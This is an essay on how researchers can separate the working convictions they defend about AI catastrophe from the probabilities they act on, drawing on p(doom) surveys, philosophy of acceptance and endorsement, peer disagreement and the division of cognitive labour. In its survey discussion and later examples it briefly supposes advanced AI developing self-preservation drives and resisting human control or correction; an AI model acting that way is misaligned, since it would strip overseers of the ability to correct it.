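# Separating working research convictions from the probabilities of AI catastrophe that guide action

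## Why one researcher might use two probabilities of AI catastrophe

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. Many state their view as a probability, informally called p(doom), and their figures range from nearly zero to nearly one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero.

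Researchers use their views on AI catastrophe both in their research and in decisions outside it. Someone who expects AI systems to slip out of human control will study different problems from someone who expects them to remain tools. Outside her research, the same person may have to tell a government how urgently to regulate, or decide how much to pay into a pension. She may not need to use the same probability for these decisions as for her research. She might work from the view that catastrophe is likely, develop it and defend it against critics, but still advise, save and plan using a more moderate probability because many competent colleagues think she is wrong. An opponent who works from the view that catastrophe is very unlikely could also use a more moderate probability for such decisions.

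A researcher's *working conviction* is the picture of the risk that she accepts, develops and defends in her research. Her *action credence* is the probability she uses for decisions with consequences outside the inquiry. Keeping the two apart can look like ordinary modesty or like saying one thing and doing another. Which it is depends on exactly what she keeps apart.

### How far apart the experts are

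To find out what explains the spread, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had published or worked in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a major conference in the area. Of these, 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, half from machine learning and half from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Then they read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

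The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch a misbehaving AI off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. The sample split almost evenly on several statements, with 43% agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated and 51% agreeing that self-preservation drives will emerge. The passages barely changed anyone's views, although they ranged from a vivid near-future scenario to a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe.

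Some 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Given the 43% who called the risks overstated, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a person can think colleagues exaggerate a danger and still want people to work on it. But even a coarse questionnaire shows some difference between what experts think of a claim and what they think anyone should do about it.

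Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The survey is decent evidence that the clusters exist, but rather weak evidence about why they exist. The correlation is only −0.23, or about 5% of the variance, and the cause could run the other way, with people reading about the worry because they already find it convincing. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

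It also contains no probabilities. The largest source of those is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, cites the survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for one wording, which covered extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to come, averaged 50.5% on a slightly different version of the question.

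The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a standing panel of AI experts, who answered questions in May and June 2026. One question concerned the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. The median was 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. So two experts could agree about how dangerous each kind of future is and still give very different overall probabilities of catastrophe, because they expect different futures.

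These numbers are also hard to interpret because Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the probability of the outcome without specifying whether to take other people's views into account. A researcher whose own reading of the arguments points to 50%, but who lowers this to 15% because so many able colleagues disagree, could honestly have given either answer.

### Credence, belief and acceptance

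A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, given as a probability. If someone's credence in a catastrophe is 0.15, she would consider £15 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens, assuming someone would still be around to pay. Full belief is all or nothing, and means taking the claim to be true and treating the matter as settled. Even a very high credence doesn't require full belief. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million knows she will almost certainly lose, but she still doesn't throw the ticket away. Most people who give a p(doom) of 5% or 20% fully believe neither that AI will cause a catastrophe nor that it won't.

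To *accept* a claim is to take it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Several philosophers have developed versions of this idea, with differing aims.

Bas van Fraassen's 1980 account of acceptance is about scientific theories. Paglieri describes it in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* in order to criticise it. On van Fraassen's account, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true. She can stay neutral about the unobservable entities it describes. She also commits to a research programme in which she tries to make sense of new phenomena with the theory's concepts. That commitment is neither true nor false, though events may vindicate it. A researcher who doubts a theory predicting human extinction from AI can make the same commitment, but she can't accept the theory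 in van Fraassen's full sense. Extinction would be observable, so accepting the theory would require believing the prediction. The philosopher Will Fleisher has more recently described a lasting commitment of this kind, which he calls endorsement and which does not require belief.

In 1992, L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, which we cannot choose, from acceptance, which we can adopt or drop at will. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, while acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise. A researcher who cannot make herself believe that advanced AI will resist correction can still decide to reason from that assumption for the next five years.

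Michael Bratman, also writing in 1992, was concerned with practical reasoning. He pointed out that we often accept something in one context but not in another, whereas it makes little sense to believe something in only some contexts. One of his examples is a person planning a building project who has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. Say the carpenter will charge between £8,000 and £12,000 and the plumber between £4,000 and £8,000. To decide whether he can afford the whole job at once, the planner assumes that both bills will be at the top of their ranges and budgets £20,000. If a friend then offers a bet on who can guess the final cost more closely, he will say something nearer £16,000. His opinion about the costs hasn't changed, but he accepts the high figure only for the budget.

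Paglieri thinks cases like this need no special attitude. The planner believes that the highest bills are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid running out of money. These two facts explain everything he does. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to AI. An official who prepares for catastrophe at a credence of 5% does not have to accept that catastrophe is coming, because the size of the loss already justifies the preparation. If she raises her probability because the stakes are high, and then multiplies it by those same stakes, she counts them twice. Paglieri similarly reduces van Fraassen's notion of acceptance to beliefs plus a commitment. This is less of a problem for the researcher, since she needs only a commitment that does not bring the corresponding belief with it, and she can have that whether or not acceptance is a basic state of mind.

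Bratman's planner accepts the gloomier premise for acting and keeps his real estimate for a guessing game. A researcher who separates her working conviction from her action credence does the reverse, using the bold premise in her research and her real estimate in her decisions. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, defended that arrangement in lectures in 1898. He said that full belief is willingness to act on a proposition in vital matters, and that pure science doesn't need such belief because it has nothing to do with action. On his account, scientists merely put a proposition on the list of premises they intend to use, and cross it off when experience goes against it. This account is difficult to apply to AI risk because people fund and read research on AI catastrophe largely to learn what to do, and a researcher who defends a theory at a workshop may brief a minister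 about it the same day.

### When competent people disagree

The usual reason for adopting the moderate number is that other experts disagree, and philosophers have argued for two decades about how much weight such disagreement should carry. They usually start with *epistemic peers*, people who know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, careful and free of bias. According to *conciliationism*, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move their credence towards the peer's, while *steadfastness* is the view that they may sometimes leave it unchanged.

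The standard argument for conciliationism uses the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If both have been equally reliable in the past, neither should be more confident in her own answer than in her friend's before rechecking. Defenders of steadfastness usually reply that what the evidence supports doesn't depend on what people conclude from it, so if one person has weighed it correctly, someone else's mistake doesn't make it weaker.

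Even a convinced conciliationist has to decide how far to move their estimate toward a peer's. Suppose two peers put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and 2%. The average is 26%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49. That gives odds of 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. Each result is a *compromise estimate*, a single probability made by combining the estimates of people who disagree, but the first is about twice the second.

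It is also unclear who counts as a peer. Kraay, in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, discusses Nathan King's point that people in real disputes seldom have the same evidence or the same skill in handling it. King suggests a looser principle, on which a person should lose some confidence unless she has reason to think her overall position makes her more likely to be right. This principle will not settle much among AI researchers. In Field's data, the safety specialists knew the safety literature better than the others did, but knew somewhat less about how machine learning works. Each camp can therefore point to something the other knows less about, and they disagree about which gap matters more.

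Catherine Elgin, whose view Kraay defends, argues that the debate should be about what to go on accepting, since nobody can believe or stop believing at will. She imagines a palaeontologist named Jack who becomes a conciliationist and stops accepting any claim his colleagues dispute. He is left with very few premises to reason from, and if the whole profession did the same, palaeontology would nearly come to a halt. Elgin concludes that where the evidence is equivocal and the people on both sides are competent, the community may learn more if each side tests its own view by continuing to build on it. She claims only that holding out can be rational, not that anyone is obliged to do it. Her definition of acceptance covers using a claim as a basis for action only "where our interests are cognitive," which includes choosing the next experiment but not saving for retirement.

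Inquirers might get the same benefit by merely entertaining rival views. Kraay replies with experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, who found that groups with a real dissenter did better than groups where somebody played devil's advocate. He takes this to favour acceptance, but it may not. A researcher who builds on a view she thinks is 15% likely to be right is neither a sincere dissenter nor someone playing a part, and the comparison doesn't show which she would resemble in practice.

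Dorst's *Rational Polarization* gives a reason to doubt that the split alone shows one camp to be irrational, which would let the other ignore it. On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person's credence in a claim now must equal her expectation of her rational credence later: *P*(*q*) = E[*P*′(*q*)], where *P*′ is the credence it will be rational to have after the new evidence. So she can never rationally foresee which way her opinion will drift. Dorst proves that she can if and only if the evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that it is unclear how one ought to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle in which a player judges whether a string with missing letters can be completed. Suppose half of the strings can be completed, and she finds the answer to half of those. Her confidence jumps to 100% on that quarter of the strings. On the rest, a standard Bayesian who knew these rates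 would drop to 33%, and her average would stay at 50%. But a failed search is hard to interpret, because she may just have missed the word, and Dorst argues that she should then stay near 50%. If she drops only to 47%, her average over many strings rises to about 60%. She can expect each search to make her more accurate, yet a long series of searches will predictably move her opinion in one direction.

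Something like this could have happened to AI researchers. People look hardest for flaws in arguments they already doubt. A flaw is plain once somebody has found it, but failing to find one may only mean not having looked hard enough. If so, neither camp can dismiss the other as unreasonable. But that doesn't settle what probability to act on. Two people can each reason sensibly and arrive at 2% and 50%, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the danger. Dorst does not give up his own contested political opinions after learning how predictable they were. Someone else could take the same theorem as a reason to move towards the middle, and the proof is compatible with either response.

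Knowing more exactly where people disagree does not settle the disagreement either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle decide such questions, but the best evidence on whether people could recover from a failure would come from an actual failure, and governments have to choose their policies before then.

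### Three ways for one person to have two numbers

The researcher who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% in one place and 15% in another might be doing any of three different things, which people often confuse.

She might have **two credences in one head**, really being 50% confident at her desk and 15% confident in the minister's office, with no new evidence in between. This is incoherent, as the betting test shows. At her desk she would pay £50 for the ticket that pays £100 in a catastrophe, and in the office she would sell it for £15, leaving her £35 poorer whether or not the catastrophe happens. She has the same problem even if nobody offers her such bets. When she chooses between a year of research and a year of better-paid work, both credences bear on the choice, and she has no single number to decide with. People's confidence probably does shift like this between settings,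 but that doesn't make hers coherent.

She might instead have **one credence and an accepted premise**. Her credence is 15% wherever she goes, and in her research she reasons from an assumption under which catastrophe is more likely. The higher number is then a conditional probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians make a convenient example. Take an expert who gives 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, who thinks the two equally likely, and who ignores everything in between. Her credence in catastrophe is

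0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

She can spend her whole career on the rapid scenario, quote 10% to colleagues who share the assumption, and act on 6% without contradicting herself. But after some years she may forget that the rapid scenario was an assumption, or an audience may not realize that the 10% depends on it.

Or she might have **one credence and a report of her independent impression**. An *independent impression* is a person's judgment from the arguments and evidence, setting aside what others think. Her *all-things-considered credence* also takes their opinions into account. If *C* is catastrophe, *A* the arguments and evidence as she has assessed them, and *D* the fact that her colleagues disagree, the impression is roughly *P*(*C* | *A*) = 50% and the credence is *P*(*C* | *A*, *D*) = 15%. Both can come from one coherent set of probabilities, but only the second is her current degree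 of confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has publicly given two estimates that seem to be of this kind. Reporting the impression helps other people who may want to combine opinions. If ten experts have already averaged their views with one another, an outsider who averages their answers counts the same few judgments repeatedly.

An accepted premise and an independent impression can produce the same figure, but what a listener can infer from the figure depends on which one produced it. On Cohen's account, a researcher chooses which premises to accept. She may choose one because it is fruitful or because nobody else is exploring it, so her working from it is little or no evidence that it is true. She does not choose her impression, which is evidence if she is a good judge. A minister who hears "50%" therefore can't weigh it until he knows whether it is a premise or an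 impression. If he hears "15%", he needs to know that she has already allowed for her colleagues' doubts, or he will lower the figure for them a second time.

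## A biologist who defends a theory she thinks is probably false

In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), Fleisher describes an imaginary entomologist, Ellie, who studies the brilliantly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis, which nobody has yet done the behavioural studies to test, is that the moths use them to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely to be right, but few entomologists are working on the signalling theory, so she decides to pursue it.

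The biologist gathers evidence for the theory, answers objections in print and sometimes asserts flatly that it is true. She keeps this up even though most of her colleagues disagree. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Ellie has one credence and reasons from a premise she doubts, which is coherent. But she also argues for the premise in public, which needs more explanation. Fleisher thinks she is behaving as an excellent researcher should, and he developed his theory of endorsement to explain why.

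### What endorsement consists of

Someone who endorses a theory in a field of research:

1. is disposed to assert it there;
2. thinks she is obliged to defend it there;
3. uses it as a premise in her further reasoning;
4. plans her research partly around it;
5. stays committed to it when evidence and objections count against it;
6. does not know that it is false;
7. aims, by endorsing it, to help inquiry go well.

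Fleisher first presented these as necessary conditions. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, says more cautiously that they typically hold.

Much of this list would also fit a scientist who believed her theory. The fifth condition distinguishes endorsement from belief. A believer who meets strong contrary evidence should stop believing, but an endorser may carry on, because contrary evidence sometimes turns out to be misleading and a field loses good theories if people drop them at the first serious objection. Also, nobody should believe a claim that she thinks is more likely false than true, though she may still endorse it.

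The sixth condition limits what counts as endorsement. An engineer who uses Newtonian mechanics to design a bridge relies on a theory that physicists know to be false, and she has no hope of seeing it vindicated, so she isn't endorsing it. Fleisher also uses this condition to exclude denial of man-made climate change.

### Reasons that are not evidence

Ellie chose the signalling theory because hardly anyone was working on it. If anything, that is slight evidence that moths don't signal, since experts may be avoiding the theory for good reasons. Fleisher describes her kind of reason using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Steel. An *intrinsic* epistemic reason bears on whether a theory is true, while an *extrinsic* one concerns whether taking the theory up would help people find the truth in the long run. Testability is extrinsic, because most testable theories have been false, but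 scientists learn more from a theory they can test.

Like Elgin, Fleisher thinks a field gains from having people on both sides of a question. He cites work by De Cruz and De Smedt on the small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists assign the skeletons to a new species, and others to modern humans with a hereditary disorder. De Cruz and De Smedt argue that this dispute drove both sides to look for new evidence, re-examine old assumptions and deal with objections they would otherwise have overlooked.

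Belief should respond only to intrinsic reasons. Fleisher illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Roderick Firth, in which an atheist scientist can win a grant from a religious organisation only if he really believes in God. The grant would let him discover a great many truths, but it would still be irrational for him to believe in God for that reason. Fleisher thinks he might rationally *endorse* theism, though.

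That verdict fits badly with Fleisher's reply to another puzzle. Suppose endorsing a certain theory means working in a lab near a good sandwich shop, and well-fed scientists think better. The sandwiches would then seem to be an extrinsic reason to endorse the theory. Fleisher answers that an extrinsic reason must serve the aims of a field in a way that the field's own standards allow. A chess player may win by reaching across the board to show an intimidating tattoo, but the tattoo is not a chess reason for the move. Dividing up the work in a field meets this requirement. The sandwiches don't, and a grant that depends on one's creed doesn't seem to either. An AI researcher who works from the catastrophe view because a foundation pays for such work has a reason much like the atheist's, and Fleisher leaves open how a field sets the standards that would decide whether that reason counts.

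### Why a community should split its effort

Ellie's main reason, that too few people are working on the theory, rests on older work in the philosophy of science. In the late 1970s Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Whether to accept a theory depends on how well it has done so far. A young theory with few successes can still deserve pursuit if it looks promising.

That explains why one scientist may work on an unproven theory, but not how many should. Kitcher (1990) took up this question in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, using the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory of combustion and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The essay *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes his thought experiment. Suppose that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49,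 and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If all chemists were rational in the usual sense, they would all switch theories as soon as they heard the result. Until then, if they all worked only on the theory they favoured, nobody would have been developing the new chemistry, which turned out to be right.

A small example shows what this costs. Take ten scientists and two methods of answering a question, only one of which can work. There is an 80% chance that it is method I and a 20% chance that it is method II. Suppose that each scientist who uses the right method has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer. If *n* of them use method I, the chance that somebody finds it is

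0.8 × (1 − 0.5^*n*) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^(10 − *n*)).

| Scientists on method I | Scientists on method II | Chance of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The tenth scientist on method I adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the community's chance of finding the answer, because the other nine would almost certainly have found it without her. The first scientist on method II adds ten points. So the community does best with four people on method II, even though it probably doesn't work. This result assumes that each extra person adds less than the one before. One dissenter adds nothing if a project needs a large team to make any progress.

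A scientist who only wants to be using the right method will still choose method I, and so will all the others. Kitcher thought that ambition could help. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, so scientists who want credit have a reason to choose a method that fewer others are using. In the example, each of ten scientists on method I has about an 8% chance of being first, while one who moved to method II would have a 10% chance, so she moves. A second would have a 7.5% chance if she moved and nearly 9% if she stayed, so nobody follows. Ambition therefore raises the community's chance of success from 79.9% to 89.8%, but no further. Michael Strevens later showed that a community reaches the best split if it rewards each scientist for the difference she makes to her project's chance of success.

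Fleisher accepts this reasoning but objects that a researcher shouldn't have to want fame for it to be rational to help her field. He counts the difference a researcher makes among her reasons for endorsing a theory, so someone who cares only about the truth can also rationally choose the neglected one.

### The decision theory, with numbers

On Fleisher's account, a researcher should endorse whichever theory gives the highest expected value:

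EV(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*),

where *A* is the act of endorsing a particular theory, *S* is a way the world might be, *P* is her credence and *u* is the value of the outcome. This is the ordinary formula for expected value. What makes it a theory of endorsement is a set of five constraints on *u*:

- Endorsing a theory is worth at least as much if the theory is true as if it is false.
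- An informative theory is worth at least as much as a vaguer one.
- No theory is worth less than a contradiction.
- The value rises in proportion to the difference the researcher makes to the project.
- The value becomes much higher once she has endorsed the theory, which Fleisher calls *inertia*.

Suppose Ellie's credence is 80% in the warning theory and 20% in the signalling theory. Endorsing the warning theory is worth 10 if it is true and 1 if it is false. She would make four times as much difference to the neglected signalling theory, so the values there are 40 and 4. Then:

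- warning theory: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2
- signalling theory: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2

She should endorse the signalling theory. But if so many people had already joined it that she would make no more difference there than in the crowded field, its value would be only 2.8, and she should endorse the warning theory instead.

Now suppose that Ellie has endorsed the signalling theory and the evidence turns against it. Without inertia, she should switch once her credence in it falls below about 13%. If having endorsed it doubles the value of continuing, she should hold out until her credence falls to about 2.5%. Some of this persistence makes sense, since she has built up skills she would waste by leaving. But those skills already count as part of the difference she makes, and Fleisher adds inertia on top. His reason is that fields need people who don't give up early. That supports having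 some inertia but not any particular amount, and whether Ellie is admirably persistent or just stubborn depends on the amount.

### Rival accounts of the same commitment

Other philosophers have described attitudes that would let people stand by disputed views, but most of these attitudes would not cover Ellie. Sanford Goldberg, for example, thinks philosophers may speculate that a view is right and champion it. Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, reads him as allowing this only if they think the view is more likely true than not.

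In *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement*, Palmira (2019) argues that peers who disagree must reopen the question. In the meantime they may suspend judgement or adopt an attitude that Palmira calls *hypothesis*. Someone who hypothesises a claim leans towards it as the most promising answer but still treats the question as open. She may conjecture that the claim is true, but she isn't disposed to assert it. Ellie's attitude to the theory she defends is different, because she asserts it while leaning towards the other theory.

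Elgin's notion of acceptance comes closer to Ellie's attitude, but Elgin was defending people who keep building on a view they already hold, whereas Ellie chose her theory because it was neglected. Zach Barnett's notion of inclination, which sets aside other people's opinions, also differs from Ellie's attitude.

The choice between these accounts matters for AI. Suppose a researcher's own reading of the arguments points towards catastrophe, but her credence is 15% after she allows for her colleagues' doubts. She could hypothesise that catastrophe is coming, but on Goldberg's account she could not champion the claim. On Fleisher's account she could, even if her own reading pointed the other way.

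In *How Low Can You Go?*, Jackson argues that all these substitutes are unnecessary, at least in philosophy. She thinks philosophers may fully believe their favourite theories while having only a middling or low credence in them. When they learn that able people disagree, they should lower their credence but may keep the belief. She says credence tracks the evidence, while belief lets a person take a stand. In her view, people have only a flimsy commitment to a deep conviction if they are allowed to defend it but not to believe it, and can drop it outside the seminar room.

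Jackson offers two kinds of example to show how someone could rationally believe something she thinks is probably false. In one, a horse has a 48% chance of winning and each of its two rivals has less than 30%. It seems reasonable to believe the favourite will win, although it will probably lose. In the other, an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time says that a bus from the Blue Bus Company caused an accident. You then learn that only 5% of the buses in the area that day were Blue Buses. The probability that the witness is right falls to about 23%, but Jackson doubts that a bare statistic is a good reason to stop believing reliable testimony.

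Neither example helps much with AI catastrophe. The only two possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, so a catastrophe with a 15% probability cannot be the favourite. The horse race might fit a dispute among several theories of *how* AI would cause a catastrophe. The bus case is less persuasive when the stakes are high, because anyone who had to bet on the bus company's guilt should use the 23%.

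Jackson more or less grants this. She would normally act on her beliefs, except where a mistake carries serious risk. Her example is someone who believes that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible but has low credence in that claim. She suggests that this person perhaps ought not to buy the meat, though she says she isn't fully satisfied with her answer. But on a question like AI catastrophe, she and Fleisher would both have the researcher consult her credence before acting, and they differ only about what to call the researcher's commitment.

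### Is it honest to assert what one doesn't believe?

People normally assume that a speaker believes what she says. So if Ellie writes that moths signal with their wings, but thinks this is probably false, she seems to mislead her readers about her opinion.

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher answers by separating two purposes researchers have when they assert things. He imagines Gerry, a biologist who studies whether people domesticated dogs once or twice. Gerry argues that a certain result from fossil DNA would show that domestication happened twice, that she ran the test and got this result, and that domestication therefore happened twice. Her colleagues will take her word for the second claim and add the result to the field's evidence, so she needs good grounds for it. They won't take her word for the first claim or the conclusion, which she asserts to start a debate. On the model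 of conversation that Fleisher uses, an assertion is a proposal to add something to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Anyone who disagrees has to object, and among researchers that means giving reasons.

If everyone understands this, Fleisher says, Gerry deceives nobody. He thinks being sincere means not intending to deceive, and points out that it often has nothing to do with belief. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly wanting you to stay is insincere even if she believes you will go.

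Fleisher also gives a real example. Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, published the claim that people domesticated dogs twice and went on defending it. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said that if he was being bold he would put it at 7 out of 10. This supports part of Fleisher's argument, since good scientists evidently do assert theories they aren't sure of. But Larson still thought his theory was probably right, whereas Ellie thinks hers is probably wrong.

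*The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* (Buckwalter 2022) argues that authors should believe the central claims they publish. Research depends on trust, Buckwalter says, because reviewers cannot check everything and the public can check almost nothing. The rule would stop very few papers, since an author who doubts a claim can weaken it until she believes it. For example, an author who isn't convinced that we live in a computer simulation can write that the evidence strongly suggests it, if she believes that. Buckwalter cites the physicist William Henry Bragg as a precedent. Bragg argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays and gamma rays might consist of material particles. In private letters he claimed only that this was the best model available, and he hedged in at least some of his publications.

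Fleisher sees a drawback in hedging, because a weaker claim gives colleagues less to object to. He admits that readers, especially those outside the field, may misunderstand a flat assertion, and he proposes teaching people the difference between a research debate and a public statement.

One of Fleisher's own examples suggests that this will be hard. A defence lawyer who told the court "My client is innocent, but I don't believe that" would damage her case, even if everybody already knew what she thought. Fleisher says that a scientist who admitted the same about her theory would also undermine her advocacy. But the admission should do no harm if her audience really took her assertions as moves in a debate. It undermines her because listeners still treat what she asserts partly as evidence of what she believes.

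Entomologists can tolerate that, since few outsiders act on papers about moths. But officials, journalists and investors read papers about AI risk. Researchers in that field would do better to follow Buckwalter in anything these outsiders are likely to read, which includes nearly anything that makes an important claim. Critics can still attack a conditional claim such as "If systems of this kind resist correction, then the following safeguards fail."

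Endorsing a view also doesn't justify every kind of statement about it. A researcher who endorses the catastrophe view may assert at a workshop that catastrophe is the likely outcome of present methods. But if someone there asks for her p(doom), they are asking how likely she herself thinks catastrophe is, and her colleagues will believe the answer because she gave it. She has to report her actual credence, as Larson did.

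### Does anyone work hard for a view they doubt?

Buckwalter also worries about motivation. A doubt or a hunch can start a project, but research takes months or years of hard work, and he thinks people keep going because they believe they are onto something.

Fleisher replies by counting motivation among the reasons for endorsing a theory. People work harder on theories that they invented or that strike them as right, so a researcher who wants to help her field should take her own enthusiasm into account. Enthusiasm is a sensible reason to endorse a theory, though it would be an irrational reason to believe it. He adds that a researcher who finds a theory attractive will be quicker to notice evidence for it.

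This explains how someone can work hard on a theory she doesn't believe. It is less clear that it helps Ellie, who wasn't attracted to the signalling theory until she saw that it was neglected. If people mostly endorse what already attracts them, a theory that attracts nobody will stay neglected. Fleisher's historical example doesn't settle the matter either. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren spent years defending the correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, at some risk to their careers and against a consensus that it was false. But they may well have believed it all along, in which case their example supports Buckwalter.

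### Debaters who come to believe their side

The most important objection to keeping the two numbers apart is that advocacy may change what the advocate believes. Fleisher relies on a researcher's credence staying in line with the evidence while she defends a theory she thinks is probably false. If years of arguing for the theory raise her credence in it, the number she gives the minister will reflect some of the bias that the separation was supposed to keep out.

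Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested for this in *Self-Persuasion* at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters learn their side only shortly beforehand. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and about their confidence in their position, and paid them more for accurate answers. Because the assignment was random, the two sides should on average have given the same answers about the facts.

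Before the debate started, debaters' factual beliefs had already shifted towards whatever suited their side, and they had become more confident in their position. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and also when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. In a 2019 draft, Schwardmann and colleagues also reported that debaters' attitudes had shifted.

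These practised debaters knew that their side was arbitrary, so they had good reason to discount their own arguments. A researcher has usually chosen the theory she endorses, she argues for it for years, and her reputation depends on it, all of which should make the effect larger. But nobody had asked the debaters to keep a separate estimate for making decisions, and someone who deliberately keeps one might resist the effect better. We also can't learn from an afternoon's experiment whether the shift fades once the arguing stops or builds up over a career.

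If Dorst is right about ambiguous evidence, even a perfectly rational advocate might drift toward believing her theory, because endorsing it obliges her to search harder for flaws in the arguments against it. She could catch some of this drift by writing down her credence before she takes up the theory and asking, each time it rises, what evidence raised it. But research is supposed to turn up evidence, so she will nearly always have an answer.

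### What this permits in a dispute about AI risk

Suppose a researcher's credence in catastrophe is 15%. On Fleisher's account, she may still assert in her field that advanced AI systems will resist human control, build a research programme on that claim, and keep defending it after some of its predictions fail. A colleague who endorses the opposite claim may do the same. But each must regard her own claim as a live possibility, and neither may report an experimental result that she doubts.

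Disagreement alone need not end the biologist's commitment to her theory, even if it is the reason her credence is so low. Fleisher applies this to conciliationism, the view that we should become less confident in a belief when able people disagree with us. Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by their own rule its defenders should become less confident in it. Fleisher thinks they can do that and still endorse it while the debate continues.

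The AI researcher has less reason to endorse the catastrophe view if many others already do. Judging by the near-even split in Field's survey, both broad views of the risk have enough defenders. Neglect gives her a better reason to endorse a specific mechanism or research method that few people are exploring. At an institute where everyone expects catastrophe, the sceptical view may be the neglected one.

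Fleisher limits this to the field in which she does her research. For betting, engineering and advice on public policy, he says, people should follow their beliefs and credences, because only those attitudes track the evidence alone. The line is easy to draw in entomology, but an AI safety researcher may do both research and engineering in a single day. When she chooses her next experiment, she may reason from the theory she endorses. If she then designs a safeguard for a model that her company is about to release, she is doing engineering and should use the 15%.

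## A team that scores higher when its members do not defer

Ellie took up the signalling theory because few others were working on it. A researcher might instead keep defending the view her own reading of the arguments supports, even though she trusts her colleagues' verdict more than her own. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that defending views in this way can also make a group more accurate, and his main example is simple enough to calculate.

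Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), imagines a logic team of five players. Each player works alone for a minute on a problem with two possible answers, *p* and not-*p*. Then they vote, and the team submits the majority's answer. The best player is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and the players' errors are independent. Barnett returns to the example in *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), naming the best player Violet and one of the others Ash. Ash arrives at *p*, then sneaks a look at Violet's answer and sees not-*p*. She has to decide which way to vote.

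### Why Ash might vote for an answer she doubts

If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team needs at least two of the other four to be right when Violet is right, and at least three when she is wrong. The chances of that are 94.9% and 73.8%, so the team's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 = 0.928,

or about 93%. The others sometimes outvote Violet when she is right, which costs the team 4.6 problems in every hundred. But they also outvote her on 7.4 of the ten she gets wrong.

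After seeing Violet's answer, Ash should put the probability of *p* at only 25%. But Ash's vote changes the result only if the other four are split two against two. Since Violet is for not-*p*, two of the remaining three players must have reached *p* and one not-*p*. Each answer from a player who is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by three. Including Ash's own, three such answers support *p* and one opposes it, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour. Violet's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 against, so the two cancel out and leave even odds.

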